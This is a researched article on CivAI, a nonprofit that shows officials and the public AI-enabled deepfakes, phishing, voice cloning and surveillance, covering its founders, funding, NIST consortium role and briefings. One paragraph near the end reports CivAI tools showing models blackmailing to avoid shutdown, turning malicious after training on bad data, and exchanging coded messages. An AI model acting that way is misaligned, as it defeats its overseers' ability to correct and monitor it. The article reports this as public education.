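# CivAI: its founding, its founders Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, and its history

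## How two software engineers founded CivAI in 2023

The Civic AI Security Program (CivAI) is a nonprofit organization in Berkeley, California, that teaches people what artificial intelligence can do by demonstrating it. Its staff write interactive software in which an AI system performs a task such as cloning a voice or composing a scam email, often with the viewer as the target. They show these demonstrations to invited audiences such as legislative staff and put some of them online for the public. Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, software engineers who had met at a real estate software company, founded CivAI in 2023.

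Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022. A deepfake is an AI-made picture, recording or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they never did. Phishing, which is older than both, is a fraud that uses messages that seem to come from a bank, a boss or a colleague to trick people into handing over money, passwords or data.

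Generative AI matters to phishing mostly because it removes the labor of tailoring a message to one person. Tailoring takes research, and most scammers would rather spend that time emailing many more people. A program can do both the research and the writing. CivAI makes its simulated phishing emails with publicly available AI tools and information about the target from the web, such as a LinkedIn profile, according to the May 2025 Pluribus News article *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*.

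### Two careers at Qualia

Hansen and Hiregowdara met at Qualia, which sells software for real estate closings, the last stage of a property sale. Hansen co-founded Qualia and was its chief technology officer.

Much of the detail about Hansen's work at Qualia comes from trade awards, which are meant to praise people. *2019 HW Tech Trendsetter*, an award notice from the housing and mortgage publication HousingWire, credits him with a link that passes information in both directions between Qualia, used by title companies, and Encompass, Ellie Mae's software for mortgage lenders. He also oversaw a built-in electronic signature tool and engineered a service that let title and escrow agents find a notary from a nationwide network. HousingWire put Qualia's share at more than 10 percent of all US real estate transactions at the time.

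HousingWire had already given Hansen its Vanguard Award, a prize for housing executives, in 2018. In a post about the award, Qualia said that Hansen ran its engineering department, led product development, and was the key person in setting up the platform's security.

CivAI's short biography of Hiregowdara says he studied computer science at Dartmouth College, where he earned a bachelor's degree, and then held "various roles in product management and engineering" at Qualia. It doesn't give dates or titles for those roles. Product managers decide what software should do and for whom, and engineers build it. Hiregowdara is now CivAI's chief executive.

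Both founders came from commercial software, and these profiles mention no work in AI research or government. That background probably influenced what they made. Hansen and Hiregowdara built something interactive, whereas people from a university lab or a think tank might well have begun with a paper. CivAI has presented this choice as its distinguishing feature ever since.

Electronic signatures, notaries and secure messages all help people be sure who is at the other end of a transaction, and CivAI's first demonstrations were about AI making that harder. This connection may help explain why the two engineers founded CivAI, but that is a guess, and Hansen gave Pluribus News a different reason.

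### Why they started

The release of ChatGPT led Hansen and Hiregowdara to found CivAI. Hansen said that the two had always thought AI would be "incredibly consequential for the world". After the release, they now expected the consequences "to manifest in the next couple of years" and concluded that they had to work on the problem themselves.

This account comes from one founder speaking for both about two and a half years later, and people's memories of why they changed careers tend to get neater with time. It does fit the dates, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and CivAI in 2023.

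The forecast held up well in the area CivAI picked. By the time of the interview, Pluribus News could point to a 2024 AI-generated hoax about the death of a Los Angeles Times reporter, and to a deepfake video from the week of the interview that showed former Argentine president Mauricio Macri weighing in on local elections in Buenos Aires. Montana had just become the 25th US state with a law on election deepfakes. The hoax and the video show that the misuse had begun, but not how common it was.

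The release of ChatGPT also helps explain the founders' choice of audience. According to Pluribus News, it prompted state policymakers to act, and the states went on to lead on AI regulation in the absence of federal action. Anyone trying to reach officials with decisions to make about AI in 2023 had good reason to start in state capitals rather than Washington.

### Work for state and local governments

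CivAI initially focused on state and local governments. In a press release of February 8, 2024, CivAI (2024) still described itself as a nonprofit "dedicated to preparing state and local governments for AI security risks". It now describes its work as educating the general public. The words "civic" and "security" in its full name fit the earlier description better.

One of CivAI's first products was a newsletter. In the October 11, 2023 issue, *AI Image Generation Gets Spooky*, CivAI promised to make recent developments in AI "as concrete as possible." The issue covered the release of OpenAI's text-to-image program DALL-E 3, a California executive order directing the state government to work on AI, and a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast that scammers were using on TikTok.

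Alongside its newsletter, CivAI offered demonstrations, which at this stage were about computer crime. *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats* gave organizations previews, but they had to contact CivAI for access to the demonstrations themselves. The two main examples were phishing emails tailored to a single reader and fake images made instantly. CivAI also warned that criminals could already use a cloned voice to impersonate a trusted co-worker and use AI to search open source code for weaknesses on a large scale. It expected such attacks to become cheaper, faster and available to more criminals.

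The GenAI Toolkit was a drier product, and explaining it requires some background. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI systems. The framework describes the traits of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, safety, security, fairness and respect for privacy, and divides the work of achieving them into four functions. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists these functions as governing, mapping, measuring and managing.

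Suppose a county wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about benefits. In the framework's terms, the county governs by deciding who is responsible for the chatbot and under what rules. Its staff map by writing down where the chatbot will run, who will rely on it and how a wrong answer could hurt them, such as by making a family miss a deadline. They then measure, perhaps by asking the chatbot several hundred real questions and counting the errors. Based on the results, they manage by fixing the worst problems, sending the hard questions to a human, or dropping the project.

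The county would have to work out for itself how the framework applies to its case, because a guide that has to suit a bank, a hospital and a county clerk cannot go into much detail about any of them. CivAI wrote its toolkit for users like the county clerk, and CivAI's *Press* (2024) described it as "concrete risk analysis steps" for government bodies adopting a generative AI system.

CivAI's toolkit was well timed. NIST had finished its framework, which covered AI in general, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In autumn 2023, an executive order from President Joe Biden instructed the agency to write a companion for generative AI. CivAI had released its toolkit by February 2024, before *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) provided that companion later in the year. It is hard to tell how much difference the toolkit made. CivAI's press release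 describes it as help for state and local governments "looking to adopt" NIST's recommendations, and does not name an agency that had used it.

The toolkit seems to have brought CivAI its first press coverage. GovTech, a news site read by the state and local officials CivAI wanted to reach, ran a profile on January 17, 2024 with the headline "Nonprofit Aims to Help Govt Consider Risks of Generative AI". It is the oldest article on the May 2024 version of CivAI's press page. Every later news story on that page is about deepfakes, cybercrime or elections. Reporters evidently found the demonstrations more interesting than the risk analysis, and CivAI also shifted its emphasis toward the demonstrations.

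### The NIST consortium

In February 2024, CivAI joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. The Biden administration had announced the institute on November 1, 2023, as a part of NIST that would work out how to test AI systems for safety. The consortium was meant to bring in outside help, and NIST (2023) called for members the next day. It wanted organizations that had expertise in areas such as AI measurement, system design or how people and AI work together, and that could contribute models, data, products or meeting space.

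According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), any interested organization could take part in the consortium if it had expertise, products, data or models to contribute. Applicants sent a letter of interest. Those NIST selected signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research with a federal agency, and paid a fee that VentureBeat put at $1,000 a year. NIST first set a deadline of December 2 but later extended it to January 15, 2024, according to Crouse's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (2024). NIST received more than 600 letters.

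NIST (2024) published the consortium's first list of members, which included CivAI, on February 7. It announced the consortium the next day with more than 200 members, so roughly one letter in three had led to membership by then. The members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, banks, universities, a tractor maker and several AI safety nonprofits, among them the Center for AI Safety and METR, which tests what AI models can do. CivAI is referring to its place in this initial group when it calls itself a "founding member".

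Members were to help write guidelines. VentureBeat listed nine areas of work, from secure software development to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The areas closest to CivAI's work were probably tools for authenticating digital content and the study of how people make sense of AI. CivAI offered its experience with interactive teaching material and its knowledge of state and local governments. Such knowledge of government was scarce in the consortium, whose first list included only two state government offices, California's Department of Technology and the Kansas Office of Information Technology Services. Hansen said in the release that CivAI would work to make sure state and local governments had "the tools and guidance they need".

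Membership is modest evidence of CivAI's standing. It means that NIST thought the group had something to contribute, within a year of its founding and alongside some very large companies, but not that the agency had examined and approved CivAI's toolkit or demonstrations.

It is also unclear what the membership led to. The consortium had grown to about 280 members by 2026. That year, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published any records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders therefore have little way of finding out what CivAI did there between 2024 and 2026.

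The consortium has since changed its name and purpose. In June 2025, under President Donald Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium, and it now concentrates on AI measurement, innovation and adoption. Its six task groups retain some of the older safety work, including a group on chemical and biological security that NIST is restarting. In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST said it expected activity to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests that little had been happening. NIST also limits members to one prescribed public statement about the consortium, so a press release like CivAI's from 2024, which quoted a co-founder, would now break the rules.

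CivAI may no longer be a member. Its name is missing from the list that NIST updated on October 20, 2026. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment, and NIST sent drafts to those whose research agreements were still active. NIST does not explain why members are missing from the list. CivAI may have let its agreement lapse, rejected the new terms or been slow with the paperwork. Databricks, Hugging Face, Stanford's AI institute and California's Department of Technology are also no longer listed, so the cause may not be specific to CivAI.

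## Mission, staff, legal form and funding

As a US charity, CivAI has to file a public tax return. Siviq, a website that publishes data from nonprofits' filings, reproduces its return for 2024. A Berkeley consulting firm prepared the return, and no independent accountant had audited or reviewed the accounts. The return is still the most detailed public record of who ran CivAI and what the work cost.

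### Legal form and board

CivAI is a Delaware corporation whose legal name is Civic AI Security Program, Inc. Charity Navigator, which rates US charities, lists it as a 501(c)(3) organization in the entry *CIVIC AI SECURITY PROGRAM INC* but lacks the data to rate it.

Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code covers charities, including educational ones. They pay no income tax on their charitable work, and donors can usually deduct their gifts. In return, they may not campaign for or against any candidate, and they may lobby only as a small part of what they do. The lobbying limit matters to CivAI because the organization demonstrates AI to legislators. Playing a legislator a clone of their own voice is education, but asking them to vote for a particular bill on voice cloning would be lobbying. CivAI reported no lobbying or campaign activity for 2024.

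It also reported three independent voting board members. They were almost certainly Hansen, the president, Stewart Watts, the secretary, and Francois Allain, the treasurer. For tax purposes, an independent director is roughly one who takes no pay from the organization and has no business dealings with it. The fourth officer, Hiregowdara, drew a salary and so could not count as independent. Hansen qualified as a volunteer, although he worked 40 hours a week. Watts and Allain each worked about one hour.

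Outside supervision was therefore light, which is not unusual for a charity with two employees. CivAI had the usual written rules, which required a director with a personal interest in a decision to disclose that interest and stay out of the discussion and the vote. Hiregowdara's pay was set in a "verbal discussion using industry comparisons".

### How the mission statement changed

In a February 2024 press release, CivAI was presented as a nonprofit for state and local governments. At the end of the release, CivAI described a broader aim without mentioning government: it wanted a world in which people "deeply grasp AI capabilities" and make better decisions as a result.

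The tax return Hansen signed on April 29, 2025 added a sentence to the description, saying that CivAI also wanted a world that "holds AI developers responsible for the externalities they are producing" while finding uses of AI that improve people's lives. Externalities are costs that fall on people other than those who cause them. This is a bigger change than the switch of audience because it puts some of the responsibility for coping with AI on the companies that build the models, whereas teaching a county to spot phishing leaves that job to the county.

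CivAI later put more emphasis on the general public. In the return, it still wrote that it "spreads knowledge" about AI, without saying to whom. On its current About page, CivAI says it "educates the public about AI's capabilities and dangers using live software demonstrations". On its 2026 home page, headed "Building public understanding of AI", it offers free briefings to civil society organizations and interactive tools to everyone else.

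CivAI still seems interested in reaching government officials, though that home page doesn't mention government. The About page still lists government among the audiences for its briefings. In *CivAI*, a Fast Forward job board profile, the group also mentions privately showing policymakers capabilities that are too dangerous to put online.

In every version of the longer description, CivAI calls its demonstrations a new kind of evidence, "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". This is true in a narrow sense, because someone who has just heard a program copy their voice can't sensibly doubt that programs can copy voices. But they still don't know how often criminals do it or whether a given law would stop them, and a legislator needs to know both.

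### Staff and leadership

CivAI's undated About page lists two people alongside Hiregowdara on the leadership team. Elliot Lewis, the chief of staff, previously worked in venture capital and journalism and studied English literature and applied mathematics at Yale. Andrew Yoon, the head of research, built AI products and financial software as an early engineer at Toast and Highbeam. Yoon also maintains Neoscore, an open source system for writing musical notation. These short biographies, like the founders', mention no earlier jobs in government or at an AI laboratory.

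The page does not list Hansen, and CivAI gives no reason for the omission. The last dated record of his position is the tax return, which lists him as full-time, unpaid president in April 2025. The page covers the leadership team but not the board, so it doesn't show whether he still holds an office or a board seat.

CivAI doesn't publish a headcount, but Fast Forward puts it at one to ten employees. CivAI's undated careers page lists five posts, three of them for people who would build the demonstrations or bring them to audiences: a member of technical staff, a product designer and a program manager. The page probably dates from 2025 or later, because it mentions more than 100 briefings, while the return for 2024 mentions "over 60 presentations".

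The other two posts are for a policy director and a policy analyst, who could work in Berkeley or Washington. They would "research and analyze policy solutions to address the risks posed by advanced AI". This is new work for CivAI, which had mostly shown people problems and left the remedies to them. It is unclear whether CivAI filled either post, but nobody listed on its leadership team has a policy title.

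CivAI was still recruiting engineers in the run-up to April 17, 2026, the deadline for its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement. The advertisement appeared on a website of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. CivAI wanted someone to build "lightweight projects rather than production apps". This suits software meant mainly to make a point to viewers, which doesn't need to stay in use for years.

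### Income and spending in 2024

CivAI began 2024 with $36,000, all from contributions received in 2023. It reported no spending for 2023, its first year, although it had published a newsletter by October. Presumably the founders worked unpaid, and they or someone else covered the expenses.

In 2024 CivAI raised $993,598 in contributions, none of it from government grants. Total revenue was lower, at $976,565, mainly because CivAI subtracted $22,788 for the cost of goods sold. It recorded no matching sales and didn't explain what the goods were.

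CivAI spent $406,955, about 85 percent of it on programs, 13 percent on management and less than 3 percent on fundraising. Pay was the largest item. Hiregowdara received $161,892, made up of a $125,000 base salary, $29,839 in other pay and $7,053 in benefits. Other staff earned $65,411 in wages. CivAI spent more, $92,875, on outside services that it charged to programs and did not describe further, so contractors may have done a good part of the work. Travel cost $10,041 and advertising $1,106.

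These figures understate the cost of running CivAI because Hansen, its president, worked full-time without pay. If he had been paid the same as Hiregowdara, spending would have been about 40 percent higher.

CivAI finished the year with net assets of $603,067, enough for nearly 18 months of spending at the 2024 rate. Of this, $500,000 was in savings. That is a comfortable position for a group that had $36,000 a year earlier, but one good year is little evidence that the funding will continue.

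The donors' names are not public. US law lets charities like CivAI leave them off the public copy of their tax returns. The test that separates public charities from private foundations provides an indirect clue about the donors. It checks that support doesn't come from just a few rich people by counting a private donor's gifts only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support, or about $20,700 for CivAI's first two years. CivAI had to exclude $388,184 above that cap and could count the other $641,414.

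At least $388,184 therefore came from large private donors. The sources of the rest are less clear. It includes the first $20,700 from each of those donors and some smaller gifts. Money from other public charities also counts in full, including money that wealthy people give through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that hold a donor's money until the donor suggests where to send it. A new nonprofit that spent $10,145 on fundraising probably didn't collect $600,000 in small gifts, so gifts through other charities may explain much of the total.

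### The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommendation

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped create Skype, is CivAI's only publicly named large funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes a recommendation that he give CivAI $600,000 in unrestricted general support. The fund organizes panels of evaluators who advise philanthropists on grants, many of them to AI safety groups. The $600,000 would cover almost 18 months of spending at CivAI's 2024 rate.

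Twelve evaluators took part in the 2025 round. For each application they assessed, they drew a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. These curves normally slope down because the first dollars pay for the most urgent things. Tallinn drew similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he valued letting each of them direct the next dollar. Software then divided the budget into small slices. Each slice went to the evaluator Tallinn rated highest at that point, then to the charity that evaluator rated highest.

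Suppose an evaluator has $210,000 for two charities. The first dollar to charity A scores 1.0, and the score falls steadily to zero at $400,000. The first dollar to charity B scores 0.8, and the score falls steadily to zero at $200,000. Charity A gets the first $80,000, because its next dollar scores higher until both charities are level at 0.8. The software then splits the remaining $130,000 to keep them level, giving another $80,000 to A and $50,000 to B, and both end at 0.6.

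The fund divided its evaluators into a Main Track of six people and two special tracks of three each. The Freedom Track was for work against concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track was for uses of AI that help the disempowered. A fourth set of recommendations came from a simulated evaluator, which averaged everyone's curves with equal weight. CivAI's $600,000 was the sum of all four, apart from rounding.

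| Source of the recommendation | For CivAI | For all applicants | CivAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $114,000 | $14.97 million | 0.8% |
| Freedom Track | $391,000 | $13.99 million | 2.8% |
| Fairness Track | $5,000 | $1.80 million | 0.3% |
| Averaged evaluator | $91,000 | $3.58 million | 2.5% |

The Freedom Track's large share is easy to overinterpret. Evaluators often backed applications outside their own track, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that this made the divisions less meaningful. The Freedom Track's evaluators also recommended more than three times the $4 million at the top of their expected range, so they were generous to many groups. The $5,000 from the Fairness Track doesn't necessarily mean that its evaluators disliked CivAI. Additional money is less valuable to a charity that others have already funded, and the other tracks may have backed CivAI first.

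The method deliberately favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over ones that everyone finds acceptable, so one enthusiastic evaluator could account for most of the $391,000. The $91,000 is better evidence of wider support, because about two thirds of the entries on the list got nothing from the averaged evaluator. But one very high rating can also raise an average.

CivAI's recommendation had no matching condition, so CivAI didn't have to raise money elsewhere first. The fund still cautioned that some recommendations might never become grants if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to complete. There is no public confirmation that CivAI received the $600,000. Its 2025 tax return would show whether its income rose, but the latest return on Siviq is for 2024, and even a newer one would not name the donors.

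The evaluators thought CivAI could use more money. To guide other donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reran the simulation with a bigger budget and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). CivAI would get another $90,000 if the round grew by $5 million, or $410,000 if it grew by $15 million. The larger amount includes the smaller one and would have brought CivAI's total to $1.01 million. No donor had promised any of this extra money.

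CivAI's share of the extra money is larger in the second scenario, at 2.7 percent compared with 1.8 percent. This suggests that the evaluators still saw good uses for money at CivAI after their other favorites had been funded. But the two shares aren't fully comparable, because the simulation used a simpler rule to divide the last $10 million among the evaluators.

Tallinn also funded a 2026 round, in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including grants for new themes such as climate change and animal welfare. Applications for the main round closed on April 22, and the fund planned to announce the results in September. It is not publicly known whether CivAI applied. A recommendation in 2025 would not have carried over, since earlier recipients must apply again and the evaluators change each round.

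## The demonstrations and the officials who used them

CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings since 2023. It says its briefings for civil society groups, which are free, have covered AI-assisted cybercrime, deepfakes and fraud against older people, while those for government audiences cover topics including elections and biological risks. CivAI has not published a list of the briefings or said how many people attended. Most public information about them comes from the few that journalists attended or heard about from attendees.

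Many of CivAI's early demonstrations were about elections. In April 2024 it showed Washington State's Public Disclosure Commission, an election oversight body, how easily AI generates misinformation. A month later the Boston broadcaster GBH covered the Massachusetts legislature's debate on campaign deepfakes. CivAI notes that the story included one of its fake headlines, "Massachusetts Aide Fired for Leaking Sensitive Data to China". The most detailed accounts of the election demonstrations come from Arizona.

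### Arizona's election exercises

Arizona began using deepfakes to train election workers without CivAI. In December 2023 Secretary of State Adrian Fontes, who oversees the state's elections, held a two-day exercise for election workers at a hotel near Phoenix. Ten teams ran imaginary counties on budgets too small to buy every protection offered. They listened to voicemails in which AI-generated voices of Fontes's staff told them to keep polling places open because of court orders that didn't exist. A video of Fontes had welcomed them, and the real Fontes didn't tell them it was fake until the end. The Institute for the Future, a research group, made the deepfakes, according to Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024).

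CivAI took part five months later, when Fontes held a shorter version for journalists on May 9, 2024. Before the game began, Hiregowdara made a deepfake of Hank Stephenson of the Arizona Agenda, who was in the room. Working from a few prompts and Stephenson's public LinkedIn profile, the software wrote a story about him committing fraud and made a photo of him in an orange jumpsuit, with a New York Times watermark. *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2024) describes the demonstration and the game, in which MacDonald-Evoy played an official of "Citrus County", with $30,000 to spend. The team received a suspicious email asking for its username and password, then a follow-up voicemail in the voice of one of Fontes's aides. The team phoned the aide to check, as election workers had practiced doing in December.

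Michael Moore, Fontes's chief information security officer, said that CivAI's staff "actually made content in front of the whole audience" to show how easy it was. He told The Cipher Brief that people at the exercises had not realized how accessible the tools were (*How 2024 battleground states are preparing for AI election threats*, 2024).

CivAI also gave Moore its training tool to use himself. He told Pluribus News that by May 2025 he had shown the demonstration to election officials in all 15 Arizona counties and to three or four other secretary of state offices. This is the clearest known case of officials seeing the software without CivAI staff present. It is not clear whether CivAI counts these showings as briefings.

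The best examples of changed behavior come from the December exercise. Dana Lewis, the recorder of Pinal County, removed some of her Facebook friends afterward and began posting photos that showed only a corner of her face. Constance Hargrove, who runs elections in Pima County, told her staff to check with her in person if an email from her seemed out of character. Both had seen the Institute for the Future's deepfakes, so CivAI can't take credit for either change. The only evidence of the effect of CivAI's own tool is Moore's impression that more people now say, "Oh wow, I really get it now". He thinks the tool works because it is personal: "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you."

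### The Deepfake Sandbox and television

CivAI had kept its cybercrime demonstrations private to prevent misuse. On July 23, 2024, it released the Deepfake Sandbox, a free public web page where visitors make a fake picture of themselves and then read about what such pictures could do to society. CivAI promised the picture in under 30 seconds in its press release, and now says five seconds on its website. Hansen said that AI was "going to hit society like a truck" and that people had "a right to know", according to SystemTek's *Experts Launch New Deepfake Tool to Educate Public on AI Capabilities* (2024), a repost of the release.

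A public tool has to be safer than a private one, which can make it less personal. For example, CivAI's online phishing demonstration addresses its messages to a celebrity or a fictional character, presumably so that nobody can use it against a colleague. Visitors learn what the software can do, but they don't experience being the target, which Moore considers very effective.

Three weeks after the launch, the Disinformation Desk at Scripps News had CivAI deepfake the news organization to see how AI could affect the election. Reports that Iran had tried to infiltrate the Harris and Trump campaigns were circulating that week. The test showed what CivAI's software could do to journalists who had agreed to take part, and did not uncover any foreign deepfake. A CBS station in the Bay Area covered CivAI in September, and ABC News in October. Television probably reached many more people than the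 briefings, but viewers only watched someone else try the software, and CivAI's case for demonstrations depends on people trying it themselves.

On ABC, Hansen also gave advice on spotting fakes. He said that, "at least for now", viewers could look for the wrong number of fingers in a picture and listen for robotic speech or small stutters in a recording (Dwyer and Herndon, 2024, *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway*). He was right to qualify the advice, because by February 2026 CivAI was warning that within a year it might be impossible to tell from a video's content alone whether AI had made it. Calling back to check would still work, but officials who had learned in 2024 to count fingers would need new training.

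### Testimony in Texas

CivAI has also testified to Texas legislators, but it is unclear in which chamber. Pluribus News says the founders appeared before the House select committee on artificial intelligence. CivAI's press page has the line "CivAI testifies to the Texas Senate" under a Dallas television report of September 17, 2024.

Both accounts may be right, if CivAI testified twice. If only one is, the House is perhaps more likely, because Pluribus News names a particular committee and it is easy to make a mistake in a one-line caption. But CivAI ought to know where it testified. The committees' witness lists would settle the matter. Neither account describes the testimony, so for now they show only that CivAI testified.

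### The Sacramento briefing

In mid-May 2025, CivAI gave a briefing in Sacramento for California legislative staff. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy and Common Cause California, an advocacy group, sponsored the event. Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic state assemblymember, agreed to be the target of the demonstration. He was a tech entrepreneur and sat on the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

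CivAI showed the staffers simulated phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and invented news articles that made their subjects look scandalous. It cloned Lowenthal's voice and image, and he called the results "strikingly accurate".

In another part of the briefing, AI produced fake news stories and tweets about polling stations closing on Election Day because of threats, which might keep voters at home. Hansen had told ABC the previous autumn that manipulating turnout was in some ways easier than changing people's minds. Arizona's officials had rehearsed a similar case in 2024, in which a fake headline reported shootings at polling places and a one-day delay to the vote.

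Lowenthal told Pluribus News that the presentation was "a wake-up call for policymakers" and showed that regulation was falling far behind the technology. His background and his committee probably made him easier to convince than most people in the Capitol. A good clone of his voice is also not evidence that regulation is behind.

Governor Gavin Newsom had already signed at least 17 bills on generative AI in 2024, and California's legislators were considering dozens more AI bills that spring. According to CivAI's press page, a May 22, 2025, New York Times story about deepfake laws linked to CivAI's deepfake demonstration, which a California lawmaker had publicly cited. There is no sign that the briefing changed a bill or a vote.

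Pluribus News also reports that CivAI had presented to NIST staff, police and other law enforcement officials from the Washington, D.C., area, a multistate group of lawmakers studying AI regulation, and AARP, the large organization for older Americans. Its demonstration was also part of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. These are good audiences for such a small group, but nobody has reported what those audiences did afterward.

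### Biological risks in private

By the time of the Sacramento briefing, CivAI had a newer demonstration of how AI could increase the threat of biological attacks. In August 2025, the news service News From The States quoted the group in an article on the subject. On its press page, CivAI summarizes its contribution as "frontier AI lowering barriers to dangerous bio design", where "frontier AI" means the most capable models of the day.

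Firsthand experience is much less useful here. Anyone who knows Lowenthal can judge a clone of his voice, but hardly any legislator can judge whether an AI system's answer to a biology question is correct, let alone whether a person with bad intentions could use it in a laboratory. The audience has to trust CivAI or any specialists who have checked the material. Keeping the demonstration private is sensible, but it also keeps most outside experts from assessing whether it is sound.

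### Public tools in 2025 and 2026

CivAI released a voice game, *We Need to Talk*, on August 19, 2025. Players speak aloud to AI characters and try to win them over in awkward situations, learning how it feels to argue with a machine that talks back. The game involves no scam or victim. Less than a month after its release, the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, showed it at a Vatican meeting of prominent thinkers.

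Another tool shows how 20 leading AI models answer ethical, social and political questions, so that visitors can compare the answers with each other and with their own. In January 2026 the news site The Decoder reported that the answers from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, consistently favored Musk over Mahatma Gandhi.

This is closer to a measurement than anything CivAI did on stage, because every model gets the same questions. But it only measures answers to a questionnaire, and a model that ranks Musk above Gandhi when asked to choose might not flatter Musk in ordinary conversation.

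Several other tools on CivAI's site show how AI systems themselves behave, whereas the early demonstrations showed what criminals could do with them. In one, leading models reason their way to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Another shows how a little extra training on bad data can turn a model malicious. In a third, AIs talk to each other in coded messages. The blackmail example is the easiest to misread, because visitors who see that models can do this in one scenario might wrongly conclude that they often do.

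CivAI also uses written material to reach officials who will never get a live briefing. It has written articles with the National League of Cities, the National Center for State Courts and the Global Cyber Alliance. Early in 2026 it published a guide for election staff, *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026*, with an Arizona State University laboratory and The Elections Group, a consultancy that had helped design Arizona's first exercise. The guide advises staff to learn the terms and tools before the midterm elections and to look for good uses of AI as well as dangers. Written material can reach more officials than live exercises can. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, which also worked on the Arizona exercise, said in 2024 that there was "no way" the organizers could work with all 50 states.

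### The surveillance demonstration

On September 1, 2026, POLITICO ran a story about CivAI's work with lawmakers on AI surveillance. Its headline was about AI finding out in seconds whether someone owns a gun, goes to church or does yoga. CivAI's press page doesn't name the lawmakers or mention anything they did as a result.

Congress was already hearing about surveillance from other groups. In August the privacy organization EPIC had joined a coalition letter urging congressional leaders to close the "data broker loophole", which lets the government buy information it would normally need a warrant to collect (EPIC, 2026). The coalition warned that the risks grow as the government uses more AI. If Congress closes the loophole, it will be hard to tell how much CivAI's demonstrations contributed.

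*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen et al., 2026), published three months after the POLITICO story, systematically tested a similar ability. The researchers built an AI agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online, and tested it on consenting volunteers. On intrusive questions about family, relationships and location, AI agents matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated the dossiers about themselves as highly accurate, and their median estimate of the time a person would need to produce one was 30 hours. One participant wrote that the agent had revealed an infidelity "I thought was well hidden".

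CivAI could alarm legislators as much with one good dossier as with the study, but they wouldn't learn from it whether the software does as well on most people or how it compares with a private detective. The study helps answer both questions. Its cost figure matters most, because the price of an investigation is what has protected most people's privacy. The study doesn't show how many governments, employers or stalkers already use software to compile such dossiers.

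### What a demonstration can prove

CivAI calls its demonstrations "incontrovertible". That is accurate about what AI can do, but the demonstrations don't show how often anyone does it. A live demonstration is more convincing than a recording because the audience can see that nobody spent a week preparing the fake. But officials with small budgets also need to know how likely an attack is. In Arizona's game, a county that paid for anti-phishing training might not be able to afford a backup communications system, and a frightening demonstration of phishing doesn't help much with that choice.

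AI was used in attacks on elections in 2024. Before New Hampshire's primary in January, an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told voters by phone not to vote, the kind of attack on turnout that Hansen worried about. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the consultant behind it $6 million. But the researcher Merivaki said in Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026) that deepfakes did not play a major role in shaping voters' attitudes in past elections, because although there were many, they were easy to detect.

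Merivaki added that this is no longer true. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that campaign ads with AI-generated clips and images were "everywhere" by June 2026. CivAI's demonstrations therefore gave officials a better idea of where the technology was going than of what would happen in the election they were preparing for.

Hansen came close to conceding this in his ABC interview, when he said it was "hard to know for sure" whether attempts to manipulate turnout would show up in that election, "but the technology is there". He wasn't answering a critic, and neither founder seems to have replied to this objection directly. The best argument for their approach is probably that officials can't wait for good statistics, because the attacks will have happened by then.

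Demonstrations like these could also do harm. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports the law professor Nate Persily's argument that the main danger of AI-made media is that bad actors will dismiss something real as a deepfake, with people being fooled a smaller problem. Someone who has just watched software invent a scandal about a colleague may be more willing to believe a politician who calls a genuine recording fake. After the December exercise in Arizona, Lewis summed up the feeling as "Trust no one", and Hargrove said the group "began to question everything". That suspicion is useful when an official is checking a suspicious email, but less useful when a voter is deciding whether to believe an official. Fontes himself warned journalists at the May exercise against overreacting to AI and letting it "dominate the narrative".

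### Evidence of effect

Nobody appears to have measured how CivAI's demonstrations affect what people know, how they vote or the law. Lowenthal and Moore praised the demonstrations, but one had volunteered as the target and the other was using the tool in his own training. In 2024 The Cipher Brief wrote that it was unclear how effective the wider preparations for AI in elections were.

Arizona's exercises can't fill the gap. Teams that bought anti-phishing training were spared a simulated phishing attack, so the game assumed that training works. When the fake Fontes reappeared at the end of the December exercise, he didn't fool the election workers, but he had given them an obvious clue by mentioning that his son played ice hockey on a frozen lake behind his house in Phoenix.

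Moore could easily have tested the demonstration's effect by showing it to half of the 15 counties first, sending harmless imitation phishing emails to all of them, and comparing how many people clicked in each group. Fifteen counties is a small sample, but the result would have been better evidence than anyone has now.

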